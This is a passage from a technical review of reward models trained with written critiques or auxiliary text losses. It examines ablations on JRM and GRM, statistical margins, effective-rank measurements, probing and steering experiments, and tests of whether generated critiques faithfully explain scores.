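The gains are in mathematics, science and code, as the argument predicts, while general chat hardly changes. On safety, LatentRM does worse than the scalar model. Each safety prompt has two responses, so τ equals twice the accuracy minus 1, which gives an accuracy of about 96.5% for the scalar model and 92.5% for LatentRM. On the 480 test prompts, that is 17 errors for the scalar model and 36 for LatentRM.

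Lee and colleagues suspect that LatentRM gave safety too little weight because only a tenth of the training data covered it. Another possibility is that harmful responses are usually obvious, so a written evaluation adds little except chances for error. Neither explanation is certain, and LatentRM was slightly ahead (95.1% against 94.8%) on the safety part of RM-Bench, an out-of-distribution test.

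The differences between subjects are even larger out of distribution. On RM-Bench's mathematics questions, LatentRM reached 90.9% and the scalar model 71.1%. The original language model, with no reward training, reached 85.0% by reasoning in writing before grading the responses. That is hard to explain unless the scalar model's single pass, or the way it learned to use that pass, lacked something that writing provides. The code results support the argument less, since LatentRM gained only 1.8 points there. On another benchmark, PPE Correctness, it gained 16.6 points on mathematics but lost 8.7 on instruction-following.

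Part of LatentRM's advantage may come from having all the candidates in context, where it can compare them, rather than from writing. The scalar baseline scores each response separately. Testing a scalar model that sees all the candidates but no evaluation would show how much this matters. Each method had only one training run, so the 0.006 difference between the multitask version and LatentRM may be noise.

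### The same weights with and without the critique

Three accuracies would show how much of the benefit depends on reading the critique. Let $B$ be the accuracy of the ranking-only baseline. Let $T$ be the accuracy of a model trained on critiques when it scores without one, and $R$ the accuracy of the same weights when they score with one. Then

$$R - B = (T - B) + (R - T).$$

The first bracket is the value of training on critiques and the second is the value of reading them. The papers on CLoud and Critic-RM report $R$ and $B$ but not $T$, and so does *MM-RLHF* in its main experiments. The paper on JRM reports $T$ and $B$.

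A single training run would give both $T$ and $R$ if the model had one score token before the critique and another after it, and was trained to score at both. This would measure $T$ more fairly than deleting the critique from CLoud's input. CLoud's scalar head has only learned to score from the end of a critique, so its accuracy would probably fall without one even if the critique had contributed nothing.

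The closest published evidence comes from generative reward models, which can give a verdict with or without reasoning first. In the earlier results for the 8-billion-parameter Fast-Slow Thinking RM, the value of training was close to zero (−0.3 to 0.7 points across three benchmarks), while the value of reading was 4.4 to 8.0 points. The estimate for training may be too low, because the model was no longer trained to make immediate choices once it began learning to reason.

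Results for other generative models are mixed. RefReward-SR, a reward model for image super-resolution, keeps its performance when it skips its reasoning, but RewardAnything, which judges text responses against principles written in the prompt, loses accuracy. The difference may be due to the tasks, since flaws in an image may be easier to judge in a single pass, as with JRM's edited images.

Ye and colleagues asked Command R+, which had no training as a reward model, to grade each response from 0 to 10, either immediately or after writing a critique. Writing a critique first raised accuracy from 6.7% to 36.9% on reasoning and from 27.7% to 36.4% on hard chat. Guessing between the two responses would score far above 6.7%, so the judge probably often gave both the same grade, which counted as an error. Critiques may therefore have helped partly by reducing ties, which scalar heads rarely produce.

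### What the writing costs

CLoud's published sample critiques are about 300 words long, or roughly 400 tokens. If the prompt and response together also take up 400 tokens, writing the critique roughly doubles the computation. The delay grows much more, because the model writes the critique one token at a time.

By a rough calculation, an 8-billion-parameter model on an H100, a common data-centre chip, takes about a hundred times as long to score a response if it writes a critique first. The weights take up 16 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, and the chip has to read them from memory for every new token. At 3.35 terabytes per second, that takes 4.8 milliseconds per token, or 1.9 seconds for a critique of about 400 tokens. Scoring without a critique takes a single pass over the prompt and response, perhaps 10 to 20 milliseconds. The gap is smaller when the chip handles many responses together,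 because each reading of the weights then serves all of them.

Reinforcement learning multiplies the compute that critiques require. Lee and colleagues' training run used 51,200 responses, from 100 steps with 128 prompts per step and four responses per prompt. Critiquing them all at CLoud's length would take about 20 million tokens. Averaging the scores from 32 critiques per response, as Yu and colleagues did in some tests, would raise the total to about 655 million. In their tests, averaging raised Critic-RM's RewardBench accuracy by 0.5 points with ranked critiques and 0.9 with summarized ones.

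Writing critiques only when the immediate verdict is uncertain takes less compute than writing them every time. Fast-Slow Thinking RM makes an immediate choice, then generates written reasoning only if its confidence is low. A scalar model could do something similar with the gap between two scores. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 1.39 corresponds to 80% confidence, so a developer might request critiques only for pairs with smaller gaps. If 30% of pairs had smaller gaps, the average would drop from 400 critique tokens per response to 120.

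Writing a critique only when the quick score has low confidence depends on that confidence being low when the score is wrong. A model that has learned to prefer long responses may score a long, incorrect one with high confidence, and would then skip the critique that might have exposed the mistake. A training-only critique loss could be useful even if reading critiques turns out to matter more, provided it makes the quick score more accurate or its confidence more reliable.

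## Does it matter what the text says?

If a text loss only protects the backbone, a critique should have no advantage over other sensible text. The JRM and GRM papers each tested this by changing the text while keeping the preference data the same. JRM needed text that matched the sample, while GRM gained almost as much from unrelated text on most tests. Whether a critique works better than a plain description is less certain than the published scores suggest, because the test sets are small.

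### Four kinds of text for the same images

Yang and colleagues trained JRM on the same 200,000 samples with four kinds of target text, all written by GPT-5:

- Score-matched critiques, which GPT-5 wrote to justify the annotators' scores, are the ones behind the published model.
- Score-free critiques describe an edit's successes and failures, but GPT-5 saw only the images and the instruction.
- Captions briefly describe the original image, the edited image and the main change. The prompt told GPT-5 not to judge the edit.
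- Shuffled critiques are the score-matched ones in random order, so each sample comes with a critique of some other edit.

| Text that the model learned to predict | EditReward-Bench (%) | Change | MMRB2 (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ranking-only baseline) | 79.2 | – | 65.2 | – |
| Shuffled critiques | 68.3 | −10.9 | 59.2 | −6.0 |
| Captions | 82.3 | +3.1 | 67.1 | +1.9 |
| Score-free critiques | 84.0 | +4.8 | 68.2 | +3.0 |
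| Score-matched critiques | 85.1 | +5.9 | 69.3 | +4.1 |

Captions alone produced 3.1 of the full 5.9-point gain on EditReward-Bench (53%) and 1.9 of the 4.1-point gain on MMRB2 (46%). Critiques that GPT-5 wrote without seeing the score produced 81% and 73% of the respective gains. On EditReward-Bench, replacing captions with these critiques added 1.7 points, and letting GPT-5 see the score added the remaining 1.1.

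Yang and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes mainly from evaluative text that matches the sample. The order of the results fits that conclusion, but about half of the gain required no evaluative text, and the later steps are small enough to be due to chance.

### How much could be chance

Two benchmarks share the name EditReward-Bench. JRM was tested on the one introduced in *EditScore* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), as the matching scores for GPT-5 and other models confirm. The top score on the other, from *EditReward* (2025), is only 38.4%. *RubricRM* (2026) calls them EditScore-ERB and EditReward-ERB. The *EditScore* benchmark has 3,072 preference pairs, and the table above reports results on the 1,238 that concern overall quality. MMRB2 has 1,000 pairs for image editing (*Multimodal RewardBench 2*; Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025).

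The number of pairs is a bigger limitation than the reliability of the labels, which is fairly high. Annotators agreed on 96.3% of the editing pairs that Hu and colleagues kept. For overall quality on EditReward-Bench, the rankings from one pair of experts matched the majority view of a larger group about 97% of the time.

An accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ independent pairs has a standard error of

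$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

On EditReward-Bench, the standard error is 1.15 points for the baseline and 1.01 for JRM. If the two models' errors were unrelated, the standard error of the difference would be √(1.15² + 1.01²), or 1.53 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of 3.0 points, well below the gain of 5.9. On MMRB2, the same calculation gives a margin of 4.1 points, the same size as the gain.

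These margins are probably too wide, because both models judge the same pairs and are likely to fail on many of the same ones. The standard error really depends on $q$, the share of pairs that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If the accuracies differ by $d$, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{q-d^2}{n}}$$

The JRM paper doesn't report $q$. For the baseline and JRM on EditReward-Bench, $q$ would be about 30% if their errors were unrelated. If $q$ is half that, the margin falls from 3.0 to 2.1 points. Halving $q$ in the same way for MMRB2 reduces the margin from 4.1 to 2.9 points.

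The next table compares each difference with both margins. "Narrow only" means the difference exceeds the margin only if the models disagree half as often as they would if their errors were unrelated.

| Comparison | EditReward-Bench | Exceeds the margin? | MMRB2 | Exceeds the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions − baseline | 3.1 | Narrow only | 1.9 | No |
| Score-free critiques − baseline | 4.8 | Yes | 3.0 | Narrow only |
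| Score-matched critiques − baseline | 5.9 | Yes | 4.1 | Narrow only |
| Score-free critiques − captions | 1.7 | No | 1.1 | No |
| Score-matched critiques − captions | 2.8 | Narrow only | 2.2 | No |
| Score-matched − score-free critiques | 1.1 | No | 1.1 | No |
| Shuffled critiques − baseline | −10.9 | Yes | −6.0 | Yes |

Sampling error is unlikely to explain the gain from critiques or the harm from shuffling them, but it could explain the differences between captions, score-free critiques and score-matched critiques.

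Comparing score-free critiques with captions is the fairest test of whether evaluation adds anything to description, because GPT-5 didn't see the score in either case. The difference is 1.5 points when the two benchmarks are combined, with more weight on the more precise one. This is inconclusive, because the margin of error is 2.4 points if errors are unrelated and 1.7 under the narrower assumption. Score-matched critiques beat captions by a combined 2.6 points, just above the 2.4-point margin, but some of that lead may come from the annotators' scores.

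The percentages in the decomposition are even less precise, because each is a ratio of two uncertain gains. If the errors in the two gains are unrelated, the 95% interval around the captions' 53% runs from roughly 10% to 95%. MMRB2's 46% is too uncertain for an interval to be useful.

Even the wide margins may be too narrow for EditReward-Bench, because its pairs are not independent. Annotators ranked five edits at a time, and one ranking can yield up to ten pairs, so the 1,238 pairs could come from as few as 124 rankings. A model that misjudges one edit can get several pairs wrong. If each ranking supplied eight pairs and the results within a ranking had a correlation of 0.1, the margins would grow by a factor of √(1 + 7 × 0.1), or 1.3. JRM's 5.9 points would still be well above the resulting margin of 3.9.

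Luo and colleagues estimated margins for their own models by resampling the pairs thousands of times. For overall quality, the margins were 3.2 to 3.9 points, close to the wide margins here. Several of the reported differences lie outside their own intervals, so these figures may contain a mistake. None of these margins covers variation between training runs.

### What a caption gives away

Captions are a poor substitute for neutral text, because a description can reveal a mistake without calling it one. For example, if the instruction is "Change the cat to a dog and make the ...", a caption might read, "A cat sits on green grass. In the edited image, a dog sits on green grass." Anyone who has read the instruction can tell from this caption that the grass should have turned blue and didn't.

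GPT-5 also had the instruction when it wrote the captions, and the prompt asked for the main visible change related to it. To predict such a caption, the backbone has to compare the two images and attend to what the user wanted. The captions' gain could therefore come from protecting the backbone or from teaching it something useful for judging edits. (Captions also made the hidden states more varied, though less so than critiques did.)

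Captions probably contain less information about visual quality than critiques do, because a short description would rarely mention flaws that a critique should, such as a distorted hand or a missing shadow. If that explains why critiques do better, their lead should be larger for visual quality than for following instructions. Yang and colleagues give only overall accuracy for the captions, so their results can't test this.

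The captions are also shorter than the critiques, which discuss each edited region and include its coordinates. In MM-RLHF, too, annotators' short notes helped less than expanded versions of them. If a caption has 40 tokens and a critique 200, and JRM sums the token losses, the captions' total loss is about a fifth as large, which has roughly the same effect as lowering α from 0.7 to 0.32. Training on critiques at α = 0.3 gave 83.2% on EditReward-Bench and 68.3% on MMRB2, only 0.9 and 1.2 points above training on captions. Under these assumptions, the weaker text loss could explain more than half of the captions' shortfall on EditReward-Bench.

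If JRM averages the token losses instead, captions and critiques have about the same total weight, but each caption token gets five times as much weight as each critique token. In either case, α = 0.7 may suit critiques better than captions, because Yang and colleagues chose it for critiques and don't report retuning it for the other texts.

The last step of the decomposition is also confounded. GPT-5 wrote the score-free critiques from one prompt that covered both instruction following and visual quality, instead of a separate prompt for each. The 1.1-point difference may therefore reflect how the critiques were organized as well as whether GPT-5 saw the score.

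The score-free critiques draw on GPT-5's own judgment, which is better than JRM's published comparison suggests. In that comparison, GPT-5 graded each edit separately and scored 61.9% on MMRB2. When Hu and colleagues showed it both edits together, it agreed with the annotators 73.8% of the time, more than any version of JRM. Ties may explain much of the gap, since Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 61.7% to 41.9%, well below chance, when it graded edits separately.

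### Why shuffled critiques do harm

Yang and colleagues take the poor results with shuffled critiques as evidence that the gain doesn't come from arbitrary text or "random language regularization". The results show that not just any text helps when α is 0.7, but the gain could still come from protecting the backbone, because shuffled critiques are a bad way to protect it.

If the images show the cat and the dog but the critique describes a misspelled shop sign, nothing in the images helps to predict the critique. The model can reduce its text loss by ignoring the images and learning the usual wording of GPT-5's critiques, or, over ten passes, by memorizing which critique belongs to which sample. Neither requires the backbone to represent the quality of the edit, and both may displace features that represent it.

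Most of the verdicts would also be wrong. If the four scores were equally common, three quarters of the samples would receive a critique that GPT-5 had written to justify a different score. A perfect edit could get a critique saying that it failed completely. The preference loss pushes in the opposite direction, but has only 30% of the total weight.

Accuracy fell from the baseline's 79.2% to 68.3%, so this text loss did harm rather than merely failing to help, and it can't be treated as a neutral regularizer. A much lower α might have reduced the harm, or even produced a small benefit, but the JRM paper reports no such run.

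Neutral text would have to contain nothing about the edits and still be true, or at least make sense where it appears. For example, JRM could have learned to predict captions of unrelated photographs, each paired with its own photograph, or ordinary prose with no image. The second option is close to what GRM's developers tried.

### GRM with unrelated text

GRM normally learns to predict the preferred response. In one experiment, Yang and colleagues replaced those responses with passages from web pages, scientific papers and books in RedPajama, an open pretraining dataset, matching the number of preference pairs. Unlike captions, the passages contained no information about the responses the model had to judge.

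The table gives accuracy in percent for Gemma 2B. The last column is the gain with unrelated text as a share of standard GRM's gain.

| Training pairs | Test set | Ranking-only baseline | GRM, unrelated text | GRM, preferred responses | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | Unified-Feedback | 72.1 | 73.0 | 73.2 | 82% |
| 400,000 | HHH-Alignment | 73.4 | 79.2 | 79.8 | 91% |
| 400,000 | MT-Bench | 71.2 | 74.3 | 73.4 | 141% |
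| 40,000 | Unified-Feedback | 68.8 | 70.8 | 71.5 | 74% |
| 40,000 | HHH-Alignment | 70.3 | 74.5 | 78.7 | 50% |
| 40,000 | MT-Bench | 69.1 | 72.9 | 73.0 | 97% |

With 400,000 pairs, training on unrelated text recovered 5.8 of the 6.4 points that GRM gained on HHH-Alignment, and it did better than training on preferred responses on MT-Bench. This is good evidence for the protective view, since a passage from a book can't teach the model which chatbot answer is better.

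GRM's developers conclude that unrelated text is less effective when preference data is scarce. Their main support is the result on HHH-Alignment, where unrelated text recovered only 4.2 of 8.4 points with 40,000 pairs. The 4.2-point shortfall is about nine of the test's 221 comparisons. That is within the 95% margin of error for a test of this size, which is about 7.9 points if the two models' errors are unrelated and 5.6 if they disagree half as often.

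The results are more precise on Unified-Feedback's 8,000 test pairs. With 40,000 training pairs, training on preferred responses beat training on unrelated text by 0.7 points, which is less than the margins of error of 1.4 and 1.0 points. The developers' conclusion is plausible, because preferred responses also familiarize the backbone with the kind of text it will score, but no single test establishes it.

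The baseline also has a simpler scalar head than GRM, which makes the shares harder to interpret. If GRM's larger head accounts for some of its gain, it probably helps both versions of GRM equally. The shares would then make unrelated text look closer to preferred responses than it is, but the difference between the two kinds of text would be unaffected.

The experiment provides little evidence about critiques. GRM usually trains its text loss on the preferred response, which contains little information about quality because it doesn't explain why it won. GRM also gives this loss a small weight, which may be enough to preserve old features but not to build new ones. Preserving old features could therefore explain most of GRM's gain but much less of JRM's.

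### Shuffling the words instead

JRM's shuffled critiques are fluent but describe the wrong sample. In *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) tested the opposite case, in which the text belongs to the right sample but its words are in random order. They trained three small language models, GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma 2B, to answer multiple-choice questions. A larger model, Mistral 7B Instruct, wrote a rationale for each correct answer, and the small models learned to predict the rationale either before or after the answer.

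One question is whether a nerd or a bodybuilder could pitch a baseball faster. The rationale is that bodybuilders are usually stronger, which could help them throw faster. The shuffled version begins "Baseball a faster throw to ability greater".

The table averages the published accuracies over the three models and three sets of questions.

| Text added in training | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
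| None | 64.9 |
| Rationale before the answer | 69.9 |
| Rationale before the answer, words shuffled | 32.7 |
| Rationale after the answer | 73.2 |
| Rationale after the answer, words shuffled | 72.0 |
| 15 key tokens from the rationale, after the answer | 74.2 |
| 15 words similar to the answer, after the answer | 64.8 |

Shuffling the words of rationales that came before the answer severely hurt performance, because the model had to write similar nonsense at test time and then base its answer on it. Shuffling rationales that came after the answer lowered performance by only 1.2 points, leaving 86% of the gain. Wadhwa and colleagues also masked random tokens in these rationales, and some benefit remained until they masked more than about 60% of the tokens.

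The key tokens were those that most influenced the answer in a version of GPT-2 that wrote its rationale first. For the baseball question, they included "body", "builders", "strength" and "throw". These words worked as well as the whole rationale, and shuffling them made almost no difference (73.8%). The useful words connected the question to the answer, while words that were merely close in meaning to the answer gave no benefit.

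These results are hard to explain by saying that the training protects the models' general ability to write. Training on scrambled sentences should, if anything, damage that ability, yet it produced most of the gain. Training on the similar words, which were no less fluent than the scrambled rationales, produced none. A better explanation is that the text taught the models something, although what they learned may have been closer to a list of relevant concepts than to an argument.

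GPT-2 also reached its answers at an earlier layer when it was trained with rationales after the answer. Wadhwa and colleagues took questions that all versions of the model got right and estimated the probability of the correct answer after each layer. In four fifths of cases, that probability exceeded 60% by layer 32 with these rationales and by layer 44 without rationales. This gives some support to the idea that learning to explain can make a single pass more effective.

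The test sets contain 1,140, 500 and 514 questions, so the margin of error for each comparison is roughly 4 to 6 points if errors are unrelated. Rationales after the answer beat no rationales by more than the margin in seven of nine cases. Shuffling the words lowered accuracy in all nine cases, so word order probably matters a little, but the largest loss was 3.0 points and every loss was within the margin.

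This training is much like a training-only critique loss. In both, the text comes after the verdict, a stronger model wrote it, and any benefit has to come through the shared weights.

The main difference is that the small models gave their answers through the same language head that was learning to predict the rationale, so a concept like "strength" could help directly with both tasks. JRM's scalar head has no such direct link to the critiques. The questions also had correct answers, and the rationales averaged only 36 tokens. A list of words may be enough to connect a bodybuilder with a fast pitch, but "the dog is sharp and the sign is blurred" changes meaning if the adjectives are swapped.

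Wadhwa and colleagues cite work from the same period on "post-semantic thinking", which also found that rationales are more effective when placed after the answer. This supports their result on placement but not their result on shuffled words.

Training JRM on word-shuffled critiques would be a useful test. If they worked nearly as well as normal critiques, the benefit would have to come from the words themselves, since shuffled text isn't fluent. Another test would swap critiques only between edits with the same score. Each critique's overall verdict would then be right but its details wrong, so any remaining gain would have to come from the score or from general exposure to critiques.

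Both tests would need more data than the current benchmarks provide. Captions and score-free critiques differ by 1.7 points on EditReward-Bench. If two models disagreed on 14% of pairs, a benchmark would need about 3,800 independent pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size.

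## What changes inside the model, and does it explain the gain?

Unread critiques may help by protecting the backbone or by teaching it what to look for, and both explanations concern the hidden states. Yang and colleagues found that JRM's hidden states vary in about twice as many directions as the ranking-only baseline's. They take this as evidence that the backbone has internalized the reasoning in the critiques. The extra directions don't explain the accuracy gain, however, because a text loss can add directions that the scalar head never uses.

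### Counting directions

Subtracting the average from the hidden states of a few thousand responses leaves only their differences, which may extend in many directions or lie almost entirely along one. A singular value decomposition finds the direction in which the hidden states vary most, then the perpendicular direction in which they vary most, and so on. Each direction has a singular value, which measures how far the hidden states spread along it.

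Dividing each singular value $s_i$ by the sum of all of them gives shares $p_i$ that add up to 1. Spectral entropy measures how even these shares are, and the usual definition of effective rank is the exponential of that entropy:

$$p_i = \frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j}, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i, \qquad \text{effective rank} = e^{H}$$

Here are two small examples with four directions each:

| Singular values | Shares | Spectral entropy | Effective rank |
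|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.25 each | 1.386 | 4.00 |
| 97, 1, 1, 1 | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.168 | 1.18 |

Ordinary rank counts every direction with any spread, so it is 4 in both examples. The effective rank of the second example is slightly above 1.

Isotropy also describes how evenly the hidden states vary across directions. It is usually close to 0 when a few directions dominate and 1 when the variation is equal in all directions. Researchers compute it in several ways, so values from different papers may not be comparable.

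### JRM's measurements

The table adds one column to the published figures, the exponential of the spectral entropy.

| Text in training | Effective rank | Spectral entropy | Exponential of the entropy | Isotropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ranking-only baseline) | 46.86 | 3.8472 | 46.86 | 0.0897 |
| Captions | 78.67 | 4.1023 | 60.48 | 0.1223 |
| Score-matched critiques (JRM) | 91.77 | 4.5193 | 91.77 | 0.1199 |

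The JRM paper gives no formula for effective rank. The usual definition reproduces the baseline's and JRM's figures to two decimal places, so that is almost certainly how they were calculated. For captions, however, it gives about 60.5 instead of the reported 78.67. An effective rank of 78.67 would need an entropy of 4.365, so either the entropy or the effective rank reported for captions is probably wrong.

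If 78.67 is right, captions produced 71% of the rise in effective rank that critiques did, but if 60.48 is right, they produced only 30%. Captions produced about half of the accuracy gain that critiques did, so effective rank doesn't track accuracy closely in either case. The three models come in the same order on both measures, but that would happen by chance one time in six if the measures were unrelated.

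Isotropy is slightly higher for captions than for critiques, so it doesn't follow the same order. The difference is small enough to be noise.

### Why a higher effective rank doesn't explain the gain

Both explanations predict a higher effective rank. If preference training distorts pretrained features, it may squeeze the hidden states into fewer directions, and a text loss would prevent some of that. If critiques teach the backbone to represent flaws, they should add directions.

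Measuring the effective rank of Qwen3-VL-8B before reward training would help distinguish these possibilities. A value near 90 would suggest that the critique loss preserved what was already there, while one near 47 would suggest that it added something. The published comparison doesn't include the original model, but Yang and colleagues describe the result as relief from "representation collapse", which is accurate only if the effective rank was higher before reward training.

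Effective rank also doesn't show what the directions represent. A model needs varied hidden states to write almost any varied text, whether or not the text is about quality. The model trained on shuffled critiques would be a good test, because its accuracy was far below the baseline's. If its effective rank were high, that would show that a high rank isn't enough for good scores.

The main problem is that a linear scalar head uses only one direction of the hidden state. Suppose its weights are (1, 0, 0) and the hidden states for the two Python answers are (1.2, 0, 0) and (0.4, 0, 0), so the scores are 1.2 and 0.4. A text loss might change the hidden states to (1.2, 5, −2) and (0.4, −3, 4), which adds variation in other directions but leaves the scores the same. Hidden states that all lie along one line, with an effective rank of 1, could also rank every response correctly. JRM's head gives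 two scores, so a linear version would need a few directions, but far fewer than 92.

Some of the added directions may only help the language head predict the critique. Others may help the scalar head, but having the right directions may matter more than having many. *SparseRM* (2025) finds directions related to preference using a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses hidden states as a few active features. A single-layer head trained on those directions alone predicts preferences accurately. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) likewise traces each score to a small number of features.

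### The scalar head can miss what the backbone represents

Changing only the scalar head can make a reward model much more accurate, which means that its hidden states contained useful information that the head was using badly. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, tested this on pairs in which the worse response copies the better one's length and structure but has a planted fault, such as a fake authority or a missing caveat. They took training pairs that a reward model ranked wrongly and averaged the differences between the two hidden states, separately for each kind of fault. They then removed the resulting directions from the head's weights $w$:

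$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha P w$$

Here $P$ projects onto those directions and $\alpha$ is the strength of the edit, not the text weight. The edit does not change the backbone. Across eight reward models, accuracy on the targeted faults rose by 21.1 points on average.

In one of the eight, a 3-billion-parameter GRM, accuracy on the targeted faults rose from 46.5% to 82.9%, while accuracy on the others hardly changed (84.8% to 84.4%). So even in a reward model from a family built around a text loss, the head was misusing much of what the backbone represented. On RM-Bench's hard comparisons, the edit raised the same model's accuracy from 31.8% to 64.3% on chat but lowered it from 36.2% to 28.9% on mathematics.

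Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, obtained similar results with edits for attributes such as length and confidence. Their method selects the edits for a new dataset without data on which responses people preferred. It raised an 8-billion-parameter GRM's score on RM-Bench's hard comparisons from 50.9% to 63.9%, and a 3-billion-parameter GRM's score from 48.9% to 54.1%.

Hidden states can also add information to the scores. Li, Fu and Guo (2026), in *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation*, adjusted a reward model's scores during reinforcement learning so that responses with similar hidden states received similar scores. For Qwen2.5-7B, the model being trained, the adjustment raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark, from 36.3% to 42.9%. Pulling all the scores towards their average gave only 36.4%, so smoothing alone did not explain the gain.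 Assigning the hidden states to the wrong responses gave worse results than making no adjustment.

These findings suggest an experiment on JRM that would take little compute. A researcher could freeze the backbones of JRM and the ranking-only baseline, then train a new scalar head on each with the same preference pairs. If the baseline then matched JRM, its backbone must already have contained the necessary information. If JRM still did better, the critique loss must have made that information easier for a head to use.

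### Tests that would show more

A linear probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a hidden state. For JRM, the property might be whether the edit left out a requested change. If learning to write critiques makes the backbone encode the flaws they describe, probes should improve most for those flaws. If the text loss only keeps the backbone's existing features from degrading, probes should improve about as much for facts that critiques rarely mention, such as the number of people in the background.

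Raw accuracy can make a probe look better than it is when most edits lack the flaw. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026), which probes agents trained on rewards, corrects for this with

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - m}{1 - m}$$

where $m$ is the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer. If 80% of edits lack the flaw and the probe is right 90% of the time, recovery is only 0.5.

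Even a perfect probe shows only that the hidden state contains the information, not that the model uses it. *What do your logits know?* (2026) and *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) both make this distinction. To show that the model uses the information, a researcher has to change the hidden state and see whether the score changes.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) did this with five text reward models in *One Bias After Another*. To find a direction for uncertainty, they compared answers that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" with plain versions of the same answers. The difference between the average hidden states, scaled to length 1, gives a direction $p$, which they then removed:

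$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

With a linear head, this has the same effect on the score as removing $p$ from the head's weights, because

$$w \cdot h_{\text{new}} = \big(w - (w \cdot p)\,p\big) \cdot h.$$

The method reduced biases related to length, uncertainty and answer position without significantly lowering accuracy on RewardBench 2. It worked less well for sycophancy (favouring responses that agree with the user) and for preferences for a particular language model's style. A negative result for one direction therefore doesn't prove that a reward model ignores a property, because the model may represent that property in a more complicated way.

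HARVE gives another reason to be careful with negative results. Removing a direction for general style lowered accuracy on the targeted faults by 0.8 points, and removing what remained of the fault directions raised it by 5.3. Removing the full fault directions raised it by 16.7 points, far more than the two separate changes combined. Testing JRM's added directions one at a time could therefore make them all look unimportant, even if removing them together would have a large effect.

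The tests also need controls. *When Does Reward Teach State?* compares each edit with an equally large edit in a random direction. That control may be too easy to beat, because a random direction barely aligns with the head's weights. In a reward model with 4,096-dimensional hidden states, the cosine between them is typically about 0.012. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, found cosines of 0.245 to 0.340 for six concepts in Skywork-Reward, which has hidden states of that size. Two of the concepts, "confidence" and "hedging", are close to opposites, yet both had positive cosines (0.261 and 0.245), so the example pairs probably shared something else that the head rewards. A stricter control would use pairs built in the same way for a property that shouldn't affect the score.

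Nadaf also compared how much each part of the network added to the score with how much the score changed when he swapped that part's activity between the two responses. The rank correlation averaged −0.256 in one reward model and −0.027 in another. In one example, the last layers added the most, but swapping the first layer had the largest effect, which isn't surprising because every later layer depends on it. The test used only three preference pairs per model, so the numbers are rough. Even so, they are a reason not to infer what causes a score from what appears to contribute to it. The same caution applies to an attention map in the JRM paper. The instruction was to recolour hair, and the map shows JRM focusing on the hair while the baseline doesn't.

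Comparing models at equal effective rank would test whether higher rank explains the gain. One way is to remove JRM's weakest directions until its effective rank falls to 46.86, then retrain the scalar head. If accuracy stayed near 85%, the extra directions could not be the reason for the gain. The reverse experiment would train a ranking-only model with a penalty on uneven singular values, which raises effective rank without training the model to write critiques. No published study seems to have done either experiment, or to have tested whether effective rank predicts accuracy across many reward models.

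### Does JRM's critique explain its score?

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the critiques that JRM's language head can still write are useful. They took edits by the image editor OmniGen2 that scored low on VIEScore, an automatic measure based on a multimodal language model. JRM's language head wrote feedback on each edit, and OmniGen2 used it to correct the edit. The average VIEScore rose by 0.44 for the 254 edits that started below 7, by 1.23 for the 169 below 5, and by 2.39 for the 91 below 3. JRM's own scores rose in all three groups.

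These groups overlap, which hides an important difference. Subtracting the smaller groups from the larger ones gives the average change in each separate band:

| VIEScore before correction | Edits | Change in VIEScore | Change in JRM's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3 | 91 | +2.39 | +0.43 |
| 3 to 5 | 78 | −0.12 | +0.11 |
| 5 to 7 | 85 | −1.13 | +0.28 |

VIEScore rose only for the worst edits, and it fell by more than a point for those that started between 5 and 7. Some of the worst edits would probably have improved on a second attempt without any feedback, because a very low score is partly bad luck. The reported results don't include a control that retries edits without feedback.

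JRM's score rose even in the band where VIEScore fell by 1.13. Yang and colleagues conclude that the problems its language head identifies are consistent with both visual quality and its reward. The breakdown supports the claim about reward better than the claim about visual quality, because JRM's scalar score generally rose when the editor followed its critiques, whether or not VIEScore did.

The feedback also helped other editors. On GEdit-Bench, an image-editing benchmark, the average score rose from 6.42 to 6.78 for OmniGen2 and from 6.31 to 6.69 for Flux-Kontext, but only from 7.56 to 7.60 for Qwen-Image-Edit, the strongest of the three.

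A critique is faithful if it names what actually raised or lowered the score. JRM's two heads are likely to agree even when the critique is unfaithful, because GPT-5 wrote the training critiques to justify the annotators' scores. For example, if edits that fail to recolour the grass also tend to be blurry, the scalar head might respond to the blur while the critique cites the grass, and the two would usually agree. The language head can also detect a flaw for the first time while generating the critique, after the score is fixed.

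A direct test would change only what the critique mentions. If the error in the critique is green grass, a researcher could make the grass blue, leave everything else alone and check whether the score rises. Making the grass green in a successful edit should lower the score.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) ran this kind of test on three text reward models. Each explanation named a behaviour that was supposed to raise the score. The researchers added that behaviour to the lower-scoring response, removed it from the higher-scoring one, and rescored both. Explanations from GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, passed both tests only 35% to 38% of the time. Explanations from smaller models that the researchers trained on the results of such tests passed 38% to 48% of the time.

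Some failures may come from the rewriting, which can change more than the named behaviour. JRM's language head might also do better than these separate explainers because it shares a backbone with the scalar head. But plausible explanations often failed even when the explainer could compare both responses, so JRM's critiques need the same test before anyone uses them to explain its scores.

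## Does the gain hold when a model is trained against the reward?

Benchmarks test a reward model on preselected responses. Training a policy against the reward favours whatever responses score highest, including those the reward model misjudges. GRM and JRM also beat their ranking-only baselines in this setting, though other teams' tests of GRM have been less favourable.

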